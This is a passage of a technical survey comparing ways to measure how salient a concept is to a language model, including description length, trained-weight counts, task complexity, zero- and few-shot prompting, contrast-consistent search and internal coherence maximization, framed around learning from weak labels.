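| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 100 | 0.10 |

With 10 labels, EDL is lower for learning the 100 facts than for choosing a rule, but only because the model has barely begun to learn the facts. The shape of the curve is more informative than any one value. When the model only has to choose a rule, EDL per label falls from the start. When it has to learn facts, EDL per label rises until the model has seen about 1.8 examples per fact, then falls.

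Learning the answer format can distort both patterns. Given a comment and the question "Is this toxic?", a base model might continue with another question or a paragraph about online abuse. If it gives "yes" and "no" a combined probability of only 1%, the first label takes at least 6.6 bits to encode, even if the model strongly favors the correct word over the other. The model soon learns to answer with one of the two words, which adds to the EDL but is unrelated to toxicity. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer or normalizing the outputs, which here could mean rescaling the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to 1. Teaching the format separately beforehand also works.

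### Eliciting and teaching in real models

*Bits That Count*, the companion study presented at ICML 2026, measured EDL in real models. Its tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models came from several families, including Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion).

Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for the model to reach a large fraction of its best performance. As predicted, EDL per token fell steadily for eliciting and rose at first for teaching. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

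The most convincing result comes from a controlled test of prior knowledge. Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary pretrained model has already learned, so sorting tasks into elicited and taught risks relying on the same curves the theory is meant to explain. The researchers avoided this by first teaching a model the relevant skill, for example multiplication written with an operator, and then measuring EDL on the target task. The information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the teaching pattern to the eliciting one, which shows that prior knowledge caused the reduction.

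This result supports using EDL to distinguish concepts a model has from concepts it lacks. It is weaker evidence that EDL can rank two concepts the model already has, such as honesty and mathematical correctness. That comparison is the one that matters for the conjecture about weak labels. Both concepts would count as elicited, and a difference of a few bits between them could come from the answer format or from chance. The standard deviation of EDL grows roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so a researcher would need to repeat the measurement with different training samples.

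### Counting trained weights

A researcher can also limit how much of the model changes, instead of limiting the labels. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) trained randomly chosen weights and kept the rest fixed. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of weights, a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

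The gap runs from the pretrained model's accuracy to its accuracy after full fine-tuning. If a pretrained model scores 30% and full fine-tuning brings it to 70%, recovering half the gap means reaching 50%. The gap in the performance gap recovered (PGR) metric starts instead at the accuracy of a weak supervisor.

A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained weights and the share of the gap recovered, across model families, sizes and types of task. A researcher could fit such a curve for each concept and compare the number of weights needed to close half the gap, much as Checkervarty compared the number of examples needed to give a probe half its eventual gain. The weight counts are upper bounds, because a better choice of weights or a better training method might need fewer.

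*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) shows how much the training method matters. The paper uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own solutions and receives a reward for correct ones. With only 13 trained parameters (26 bytes), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, which is within 5% of full fine-tuning. The paper observes that supervised training has to put many more bits into a model for it to perform well. A likely reason is that a model trained on written solutions also learns their wording, while a reward depends only on the result.

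The same mathematical ability can therefore seem to need a little fine-tuning or a lot, depending on how the researcher brings it out. The 26 bytes are also only the size of the finished update, and finding it took training with many attempts and rewards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been trained as an assistant, so the result does not establish how little fine-tuning a base model would need.

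LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed. Donoway and colleagues report that it starts to do worse than full fine-tuning when the EDL per trained weight passes a certain threshold. The threshold is roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicited abilities and more than 1 bit for taught ones. This difference might also help distinguish eliciting from teaching, but they don't have a theoretical explanation for the thresholds yet.

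### The shortest program that adapts a model

Labels, weights and prompts all give a model information about a task. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts them on a single scale. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model learns almost all of its knowledge during pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. Critics have objected that terms like "knowledge" are too vague to test. The paper replaces them with task complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task. That program may be far shorter when it has access to a pretrained model.

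Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers built many programs and kept the best score at each length. Some contained a prompt with worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. Others contained training examples, compressed using the model's predictions, and fine-tuned the model on them. The longest contained trained weights. Prompts usually gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at intermediate lengths and trained weights at the longest.

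The shortest programs improved scores substantially. With a minimal prompt, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43.

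The program length needed depends heavily on the target score. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, so the last 6 points required a program about 275 times as long. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, stopped improving only at about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. As with learning curves for probes, a researcher has to choose the target before comparing two concepts, because their curves may cross.

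Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared base models with the assistants developers had made from them. After this further training, SmolLM3's score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following. The program length needed changed more than the scores did. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on instruction following. For the assistant version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference.

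In the terms used here, training as an assistant made both abilities much more salient. But the developers had included training data for both tasks, which could explain part of the effect. Many of the probing studies use assistant models to estimate salience in base models. This comparison is a reason not to, because intermediate training can reduce the amount of fine-tuning needed by orders of magnitude.

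### Why a cheap concept may not be a salient one

Task complexity has two practical drawbacks as a measure of salience. A program's length includes its Python script, which takes 3,704 bits for the prompting methods, so two concepts with programs of about 4,000 bits differ mainly in the remaining few hundred bits. Programs that fine-tune the model must also contain the training texts, whereas EDL counts only the labels. Task complexity would therefore make a concept illustrated by long comments seem more complex than one illustrated by short sums.

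A deeper problem is that the shortest program may simply name the concept. In the poem experiment by Wen and colleagues, the program could do little more than tell the model to choose the poem containing the word "sun". The concept would then have very low task complexity even though the model shows no tendency to judge poems that way. Weak supervision depends on whether the model settles on a concept when the labels also fit others, and low task complexity shows only that the concept is easy to request.

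EDL avoids this problem if the prompt does not name the concept, but it has the same weakness as a probe when another feature, such as swearing in toxic comments, also fits the labels. Donoway and colleagues stress that EDL measures how much prediction improves, not how the model achieves this.

EDL also depends on the training settings. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the model improves more slowly and the early labels take more bits to encode, so the EDL changes even though the model and the concept are the same. Using the same settings for every concept removes the most obvious source of unfairness, but other settings might still rank the concepts differently. In the first section, the contests between 37 properties gave noticeably different rankings for probes and full fine-tuning.

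### Weak labels and safety traits

None of these measures directly tests learning from weak labels. EDL assumes that the training and test labels come from the same source. If a weak supervisor provides both, EDL measures how hard the supervisor's rule is to learn, as with a probe. If the supervisor provides the training labels and the researcher tests on golden ones, the formula subtracts the code length of one kind of label from that of another, and the result has no clear meaning. The most informative approach may be to measure the EDL of the true concept, using golden labels, and of the supervisor's rule separately, and then check whether a model trained on the weak labels learns the one with the lower EDL.

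*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) fine-tunes pretrained models on labels of different quality. The best use of a labelling budget was many cheap labels, fewer good ones, or a mixture, depending on the circumstances. Adding a prompt with a few worked examples improved accuracy by up to 5 percentage points for the same budget, which suggests that some of the labels in ordinary fine-tuning only specify the task. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* found that some label-free methods gained nothing from larger training sets.

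The evidence is also mostly about capabilities, such as mathematics, translation, and reading and science questions. Instruction following is the closest the experiments come to a safety trait, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested it with rules that a computer can check, such as writing only in lowercase, which have little to do with honesty or harm.

Averages over a whole dataset may be particularly misleading for safety traits. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of examples improves the average loss by only π × Δ. For example, if a model learns to recognize a kind of dangerous request that makes up 1% of the data, and this saves 1 bit each time, the average loss improves by 0.01 bits per example. The effect on EDL is also small, so harmfulness could appear easy to elicit because the model recognizes common insults, even if it still fails on the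 cases that matter most. Measuring EDL separately for each kind of harm would reveal this, if each kind has enough labels.

For safety traits, fine-tuning has one advantage over probes because it can measure how a model behaves as well as what it recognizes. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a base model to judge whether answers are honest and another to give honest answers, then compare how many bits each copy needed to learn its task. The second count would have to exclude the bits used to learn the style of the answers, and these are harder to separate out for whole replies than for a "yes" or "no".

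## Accuracy under zero-shot and few-shot prompting

Probes and fine-tuning both need labelled examples, but a researcher can also test for a concept by prompting the model with a question. If a base model correctly judges whether a comment is toxic when the prompt only asks the question, the concept is salient in the naming sense. Researchers call a prompt with no solved examples zero-shot and one with several few-shot.

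### Scoring a base model as a classifier

A base model only continues text, so the researcher writes a prompt whose natural continuation is the label. Wen and colleagues gave the model a question and a proposed answer, followed by the words "I think this Claim is". The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the researcher compares two of them:

score = log P("True" | prompt) − log P("False" | prompt)

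A positive score counts as "True" and a negative one as "False". For few-shot prompting, the researcher puts solved examples before the new example, in the same format, and applies the same formula. The weights stay fixed, so the model can learn from the solved examples only through its input. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 4% and "False" 1%. The score is log 4, or about 1.4, and the label is "True". The other 95% goes to continuations that don't answer the question, and it doesn't affect the score. This method can therefore score a base model that would rarely answer when generating text freely.

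The formula does not correct for a general preference for one of the two words, so accuracy can be low even when AUROC is high. Suppose every toxic comment scores above 1 and every harmless one scores between 0 and 1. The model then labels all of them toxic, and its accuracy is 50% if half of them are. The AUROC is still 1 because every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one.

The size of the score is not a reliable measure of confidence. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on a mix of political value statements, which have no correct label, and solutions to mathematics problems. Without golden labels for the task, none of the methods, including prompting, produced much more confident scores for the mathematics than for the politics.

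### Prompting and fine-tuning in 2023

Burns and colleagues used prompting to investigate why weak labels worked so well. If a simple prompt already brought out the strong model's abilities, training on weak labels could add little. On seven language tasks, they compared zero-shot prompts, prompts with five examples and fine-tuning, using base models of many sizes from the GPT-4 family. Four tasks tested reading, science or social understanding. The other three came from a collection of ethical judgements, such as whether an excuse for not doing something is valid.

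With golden labels, zero-shot and few-shot prompting both did poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply in the larger models. At the largest size, prompting with five examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. By this measure, the concepts became more salient as the models grew, which fits the conjecture that strong models need labels only to indicate the task. The published comparison averages results over the seven tasks, so it does not show whether accuracy changed with model size in the same way for the ethical judgements as for the science questions.

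Burns and colleagues then replaced the golden labels in the five examples with weak ones. Accuracy fell, but less so when the supervisor was stronger. Prompting with weak labels was less accurate than fine-tuning on them for small students, but it matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning for the largest. Fine-tuning was still generally more accurate than prompting when it included an added loss term that reinforces the model's own confident predictions.

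They doubted that these results would carry over to future models, because their tasks were common and the models had probably seen similar questions and answers during pretraining. They conjectured that this helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles text the model has already seen. The chess results offer some support for this. The GPT-4 models were pretrained on many chess games and could solve puzzles well without any examples. Some of them did worse after fine-tuning on labels from much weaker models than they did with only a prompt.

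The conjecture matters most for abilities that nobody writes about. As a partial test, Burns and colleagues used image models that had been trained without labels and could not be prompted. An old classifier with 56.6% accuracy labelled the pictures. A linear probe trained on those labels, using the activations of a newer model, reached 64.2%, against 74.9% with golden labels. This is a PGR of about 0.42, even though the model had no names for the concepts. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore doesn't require success under prompting, at least with images.

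### Examples with random labels

Much of the benefit of few-shot examples does not depend on their labels being right, so few-shot accuracy may not measure how quickly a model picks up a rule from examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance usually fell by no more than 5 points, and on average by 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

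Other changes to the examples lowered performance more. Most of the models tested lost between 3 and 16 points when the example texts came from an unrelated source. Models that predicted the label directly lost between 5 and 16 points when arbitrary English words replaced the real labels. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what sort of text to expect and which answers were possible.

There are two reasons for caution. Several of the models were hardly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much. And GPT-J, one of the better models, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong, so the labels did have some effect on its predictions.

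In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues applied the same test to newer base models, using the datasets from Wen and colleagues' work. The model had to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct (GSM8K), whether an answer to a question that invites a common misconception was true (TruthfulQA), and which of two replies was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). They used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two. They drew examples from the training set, labelled a random half "True" and the rest "False", and scored the next token as above.

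Random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of prompts with many golden labels. The details differ by dataset:

- On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within 1 percentage point of few-shot prompting with golden labels.
- On TruthfulQA, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 13 points over zero-shot.
- On GSM8K, four such examples raised it by about 10 points, to 61%, and more did not help. With golden labels accuracy kept rising, to about 68% with 16 examples.

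A fourth dataset, where the task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written, gave the opposite result. The 70B model scored about 75% with no examples and 78% with many examples with golden labels, but it did significantly worse with randomly labeled examples than with none.

### A way to read the three scores

These results suggest a way to divide up few-shot accuracy, though this is an interpretation that nobody has validated as a measure of salience. The zero-shot score reflects how well the prompt's wording alone calls up the concept. The gain from adding randomly labelled examples reflects what the model was missing about the format and topic, and the further gain from using correct labels reflects how much it still had to learn about the rule itself.

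| Prompt for GSM8K | Approximate accuracy | Gain | What the gain may reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51% | 1 point over guessing | The concept's name |
| 4 examples, random labels | 61% | 10 points | Format and topic |
| 16 examples, golden labels | 68% | 7 points | The rule |

On this interpretation, the words "I think this Claim is" give Llama 3.1 8B almost no information about mathematical correctness. But the model can detect correct solutions to some extent, since it could not have learned from random labels what a correct solution looks like.

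The closest precedent is *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), which separates recognizing a task from learning one. With random labels, a model can only recognize the task and apply what it already knows. To isolate learning, the researchers kept the labels consistent but replaced the label words with symbols, such as numbers or letters, that have no prior connection to the text. Learning improved with larger models and more examples, but recognition did not. With the largest model and more than 16 examples, accuracy was higher with consistent symbols than with meaningful words assigned at random.

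A gain from golden labels can mean that the labels helped the model choose among concepts it already had, or that it learned a new rule from the prompt. A score with the symbols A and B as labels would be a useful addition to the three scores, since comparing it with the golden-label score would show how much the label words matter. The comparison would not fully separate choosing from learning, because a model can also attach a familiar concept to A and B.

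Model size also affects how to interpret these results. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* found only a small gap between golden and random labels in smaller models. If larger models rely more on the labels, random labels no longer just show the format but also provide evidence against every sensible rule. That could explain the results in the blog posts, where the 70B model already followed the named concept well and the random labels contradicted it. It could also help explain why weak labels lowered accuracy in the experiments by Burns and colleagues while random labels hardly mattered in those by Min and colleagues, though the tasks and prompts differed too.

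A small accuracy gap between random and golden labels does not prove that the model has the whole concept. On Alpaca, where the concept was helpfulness and harmlessness, the gap was under 1 point. But when Shrivastava and colleagues increased the fine-tuning set from about 2,000 golden labels to about 30,000, accuracy on Alpaca and GSM8K rose by about 10 points. They take this as a sign that larger runs teach the model something new. A handful of examples in a prompt may be too few to convey what separates a good reply from a slightly better one.

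### What a description is worth in examples

Zero-shot accuracy has no natural unit for comparing concepts, because some tasks are harder than others even for a model that understands exactly what the prompt means. A more comparable unit would be the number of examples that the description replaces. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, define this number as the description's effective sample size (ESS). If a prompt with a description and n examples gives the same error as n* examples without the description, then

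ESS = n* − n

For instance, if a description and 2 examples work as well as 12 examples alone, the description is worth 10 examples.

Nguyen and colleagues first work out what a description would be worth to an ideal statistical learner. The task is to find d hidden numbers, and each example reveals a weighted sum of them plus some noise. The description supplies a guess at each hidden number. Its precision, c, is 1 divided by the variance of the guess's error, so a more specific description has a higher c. With the description alone, the expected error is d/c. With t examples and no description, it is d/(t − d − 1) if the learner knew almost nothing beforehand. The two errors are equal when

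t = c + d + 1

With five hidden numbers and a precision of 100, the description is worth about 106 examples. If there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to a different task, it is worth only 4.7 examples before the learner has seen any. However specific the description is, the learner has to hedge because it cannot yet tell whether the description applies. After 100 examples, the learner has evidence about whether it applies, and the same doubtful description is worth another 83.5 examples.

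Language models fell well short of this ideal when they had to answer immediately. Nguyen and colleagues asked six models to estimate the average behind a list of numbers, with or without a sentence giving its approximate value. The most specific sentence helped the ideal learner as much as 34.6 examples would. Without written reasoning, it helped OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as much as about 10 examples, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as much as about 6, and Google's Gemma 4 31B as much as about 2. With reasoning, all three made essentially full use of the sentence. Comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" right after a prompt also gives a model no chance to reason, so zero-shot accuracy may understate what it could do with a concept's name. However, the models in this study were mostly trained assistants, and base models may behave differently.

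A second experiment used descriptions in words, which are closer to the names of concepts. The models sorted messages into two folders according to one of 60 possible rules, each based on two properties of the message, such as whether it requested a payment. A specific note left only 2 rules possible. When given with two sorted messages, it helped the ideal learner as much as 11.4 further examples would, and GPT-6 Sol with reasoning as much as 9.5. A description can also be informative without changing zero-shot accuracy. A broad note ruled out 40 of the 60 rules but did not help without examples, because a quarter of the remaining rules would still send any given message to the first folder.

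ESS can also mislead when considered alone. Without reasoning, the specific note was worth 13.5 examples to GPT-6 Sol, more than to the ideal learner, although the model's error was nearly five times the ideal learner's. The ESS was high because the model learned so slowly from examples that it would have needed many to do as well as it did with the note, even though it used the note poorly.

To apply this to salience, a researcher could compare prompts that ask whether a comment is toxic with prompts that sort the same comments into groups A and B without naming the concept. The number of examples that the word "toxic" replaces (its ESS) would measure the effect of naming the concept in a unit that also works for mathematics. However, the ESS would depend on the precision of the word as well as the model's grasp of the concept. "Harmless" is more open to disagreement than "correct" is for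 a sum, so a safety trait could have a lower ESS simply because its name is less precise.

### A stray space in the prompt

Prompting scores depend on details that have nothing to do with the concept. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts in the published code for ICM, the label-free method of Wen and colleagues, ended with a space. Llama's tokenizer usually attaches a space to the word that follows it, so " True" is a single token, including the space. A prompt that ends in a space is therefore unusual input for the model, unless a number comes next. For example, the model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but when a space is added to the end of the prompt, it continues with "1300KM from Spain".

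The same thing happened to the labels, and the most likely next tokens were mostly numbers. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly with zero-shot prompts and more with random labels. The gain attributed above to format and topic therefore depends partly on how well the researcher formatted the prompt to begin with.

For the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy about 10 points higher than Wen and colleagues had reported, and a slightly lower accuracy with many golden labels, so the gap between zero-shot and many-label accuracy shrank from about 15 points to about 3. They are not sure why, but suspect the prompt format is part of the reason. The name brings out only part of the model's information about the authors by Wen and colleagues' figures, but nearly all of it by Shrivastava and colleagues'.

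The problem also occurs with other prompts. *Mind the Gap* (2025) used multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and varied only whether the space before the answer letter was part of the same token as the letter. Every model was more accurate when the space and letter shared a token. The change also moved Qwen 2.5 72B to the top of the ranking, in place of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. A similar change could plausibly reorder concepts whose scores are a few points apart.

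The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In the number experiment, when the prompt stated a mean and a standard deviation and then gave one example, Gemma 4 12B without reasoning gave the description about a third of the weight in its estimate. The ideal weight was one half. When the prompt instead gave the same two figures as "about" one number, "give or take" the other, the model relied entirely on the description. A fair comparison between concepts would need to test several wordings of each prompt and report the variation among them as well as the average.

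### Low accuracy with a concept the model knows

Wen and colleagues provide the clearest case of a concept that prompting misses. Even with a carefully optimized prompt that makes base models behave like assistants, zero-shot accuracy on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca was often no better than guessing. Yet on GSM8K the same base model reached 77.0% after fine-tuning on ICM labels and 78.1% after fine-tuning on golden labels. The ICM labels came from the model itself, so it must already have contained the knowledge behind them. The stray space may have lowered the zero-shot scores, but correcting it made only a small difference.

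A low score can occur because the model has trouble with the answer format, tends to answer "True" regardless of the input, or associates the concept's name with a different meaning than the researcher intended. In mathematics, the model also has to classify a whole solution in a single step. Zero-shot prompting could therefore make a capability trait look less salient than a safety trait such as toxicity, because a few words are often enough to identify toxic text.

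High accuracy can mislead too, because the model may base its answers on a competing feature even when the prompt names the concept, as with toxicity and sexual explicitness. Canavan and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked Llama 3.1 8B whether public political statements were factually correct. In their dataset, correctness and political leaning were unrelated. For nearly every method they tested without golden labels for the task, the labels it produced matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. In a dataset where one party's statements were mostly true, the same behavior would have produced a good score for truthfulness.

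## Recovering a concept without any labels

Even a prompt needs the concept's name or some solved examples, but label-free elicitation uses only the model to search for a way to label a set of texts. The researcher then compares the result with golden labels. There are about 10^301 ways to give 1,000 texts a yes-or-no label, so no search will come close to the desired labelling by luck. If a search does find it, the model must have favored that labelling over the alternatives, so the concept is salient in the competition sense.

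The researcher still chooses the texts, writes the prompt and often supplies rules about which labels contradict each other. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short summary of their work on ICM, that people also have to describe the task. Most label-free results therefore combine naming with competition.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), a year before the weak-to-strong experiments. It has three steps.

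1. The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both versions.
2. The researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. This removes most of the difference between the two words, so the remaining difference within a pair should mainly reflect which version is true.
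3. An algorithm fits a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, by minimizing the average loss over all pairs.

The loss for one pair is

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version. The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. A probe that considers both versions 90% likely has a loss of 1.45.

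The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true", because a probe that gets every answer backwards does just as well. Burns and colleagues reported the more accurate of the two readings, which uses one bit of information from the ground-truth labels.

On ten datasets of questions with two possible answers, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. On GPT-J, the closest of the five to today's base models, the figures were 61.7%, 56.0% and 78.1%. Starting the prompt with several wrong answers lowered the zero-shot accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%.

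Burns and colleagues conclude that truth is often a "salient" feature, for two reasons. First, CCS could work with very few unlabelled pairs, sometimes only one, though the results then varied widely between datasets. Second, a simpler method did nearly as well, reaching 70.1% accuracy without any loss function about truth. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the first principal component), and labels each pair by which side of zero its difference falls on along that direction.

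The success of principal components suggests that CCS may depend less on logic than its design implies. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this by removing each term of the loss in turn. On five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama-2-7B, probes trained only for confidence scored 81% to 100%, while probes trained only for consistency scored 60% to 70%. A probe can give confident answers only if the activations lie far apart, so the confidence term favors directions along which the activations vary a lot. CCS therefore tends to find properties that make the activations within a contrast pair differ greatly.

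Schouten and Bloem turn this into a number that could serve as a measure of salience. For a direction θ, the score is

score(θ) = −2 × sum over pairs of (θ · x⁺)(θ · x⁻)

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the adjusted activations of the two versions. The score is high when the versions lie far from zero on opposite sides. Standard linear algebra gives the best direction, then the best one at right angles to it, and so on, each with its own score. CCS was reliable on datasets where the top score stood well above the others, and varied between runs where the scores were closer together.

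The scores show whether one property stands out, but a researcher still has to find out which property it is. On a dataset about causes and effects, for example, the top direction tracked sentiment and the second tracked truth. The order can also depend on where the researcher reads the activations. For statements about which country a city is in, the first principal component identified true statements with 99% accuracy at the answer word but only 51% at the full stop after it, where the second component reached 97%.

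### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches over labels instead of directions in the activations. Wen and colleagues put labelled examples in a prompt, hide one label and measure how much probability the model gives it. Repeating this for every label gives the mutual predictability:

P = sum over examples of log P(this label | all the other labelled examples)

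If the labels follow a concept the model knows, the others should make each one easy to predict. But labels are also easy to predict if they are all the same. ICM therefore subtracts the inconsistency count I, the number of contradictions between labels, to give the score

U = α × P − I

where α sets the weight of predictability. Wen and colleagues usually started with α = 50. The contradictions come from simple rules. For instance, two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be right, and A cannot be better than B if B is better than A.

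They illustrate the score with four statements about harmlessness:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Hacking unit tests means making a program pass its checks without doing its job. The correct labels are False, True, False, True. The table compares them with two other labellings, using invented probabilities.

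| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | α × P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |

The third row shows why the concept's name matters. Its labels are consistent, but they reverse the usual meaning of "harmless", so they are hard for the model to predict. CCS can't use a concept's name in this way to tell true from false.

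The second row shows a weakness in the score, because labelling everything True scores higher than the correct labelling. It creates two contradictory pairs, which the formula counts in both directions, so the penalty is 4. But the small gain in predictability, multiplied by α = 50, outweighs that penalty. With these probabilities, the correct labels would score higher only if α were below about 18.5.

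ICM deals with this by repairing contradictions during the search. When a new label contradicts an existing one, it lists the consistent ways to label the two examples and chooses the one with the highest U. If statements 1 and 2 are both labeled True, the options are True–False and False–True, and the model's understanding of "harmless" favors False–True.

It would take far too long to score every labelling, so ICM uses a search based on simulated annealing, a technique that accepts some changes for the worse early on to avoid getting stuck. It starts with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight, and repeats these steps:

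1. Pick an example, whether or not it already has a label.
2. Give it the label that the model considers most likely given the current labels.
3. Repair any contradictions.
4. Keep the result if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount Δ, keep it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and declines.

At α = 50, adding a label with a probability of 0.9 lowers U by 5.3, unless the new label makes the others easier to predict. The search accepts a loss of that size 59% of the time at first, but less than 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. A high α can therefore make the search reject too many labels, so Wen and colleagues sometimes reduced α to 20 or 30.

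Without the consistency rules, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca example the same label, but its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

### Accuracy with and without labels

The table shows the accuracy that Llama 3.1 base models reached using labels from ICM, compared with golden or human labels and with CCS. Wen and colleagues used the 8B model for GSM8K and the 70B model for the other tasks.

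| Task | ICM | Golden or human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is the mathematical solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) | 67% |
| TruthfulQA: is the answer true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) | 63% |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 53% |
| Author gender: which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (golden) | not reported |

ICM came within about 1 point of golden labels on three tasks. On Alpaca, it beat training labels from single human annotators. CCS did much worse on every task, even with golden labels used to choose its best layer and the better of its two readings.

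Author gender is the clearest case of a concept that people could not have labelled well. Five annotators were right only 60% of the time. ICM reached nearly 80%, so the model must have used patterns that the annotators missed. However, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% with no examples (see the previous section), so most of this information may have been available from the prompt alone.

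Recovery also improved with model size. On TruthfulQA, ICM was moderately worse than golden labels with the 8B model but about equal with the 70B model. This fits the conjecture that these concepts become more salient as models grow.

ICM failed on the sun poems described in the first section. Wen and colleagues designed that test to be impossible, since nothing in the prompt points to the sun. The failure shows that ICM does not simply find whatever rule the researcher has in mind. But the test is an extreme case and provides little evidence about moderately salient concepts.

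### Errors that follow the model's own concept

ICM's labels contain errors, yet models trained on them do nearly as well as models trained on golden labels. To test whether this is because language models tolerate a few wrong labels, Wen and colleagues made other sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. Prompts containing these labels gave substantially worse results on every task. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels work better because they match the model's own understanding of the task.

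Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same thing with a different kind of concept. They used ICM to predict how particular groups, such as people in one country or supporters of one party, would answer survey questions. They then used the ICM labels as examples in prompts for other questions. Accuracy on an international survey was 71.7% with ICM labels and 71.2% with golden labels. On an American survey, it was 81.9% with ICM labels and 81.0% with golden labels. When they randomly altered the ICM labels while keeping label accuracy within half a point, accuracy on the other questions fell by about 8 points on both surveys. On the international survey, the altered labels were no better than no examples.

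These comparisons support the idea that the pattern of errors matters as well as their number, but they do not fully explain why. ICM probably makes most of its mistakes on difficult or debatable examples, whereas random errors also fall on obvious ones, where they may do more harm. Whatever the reason, two weak supervisors with the same accuracy could produce very different students, and the PGR would partly reflect how well the supervisors' errors fit the model's own concepts.

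In the survey experiments, examples labelled by ICM helped a lot for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. With OLMo-3-7B, one of the smallest models, they led to worse results than zero-shot prompting on three of four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the method needs a base model that already represents the relevant values well enough.

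### Simpler methods, leaked labels and failed reproductions

ICM may not need its elaborate search. Shrivastava and colleagues separated it into parts and found that consistency and bootstrapping accounted for most of its gain over prompts with random labels. In bootstrapping, the model's predictions from one round become the examples for the next. The team took zero-shot predictions, used eight of them at a time as examples for labelling a new set, and used 128 of the new labels in the final prompt.

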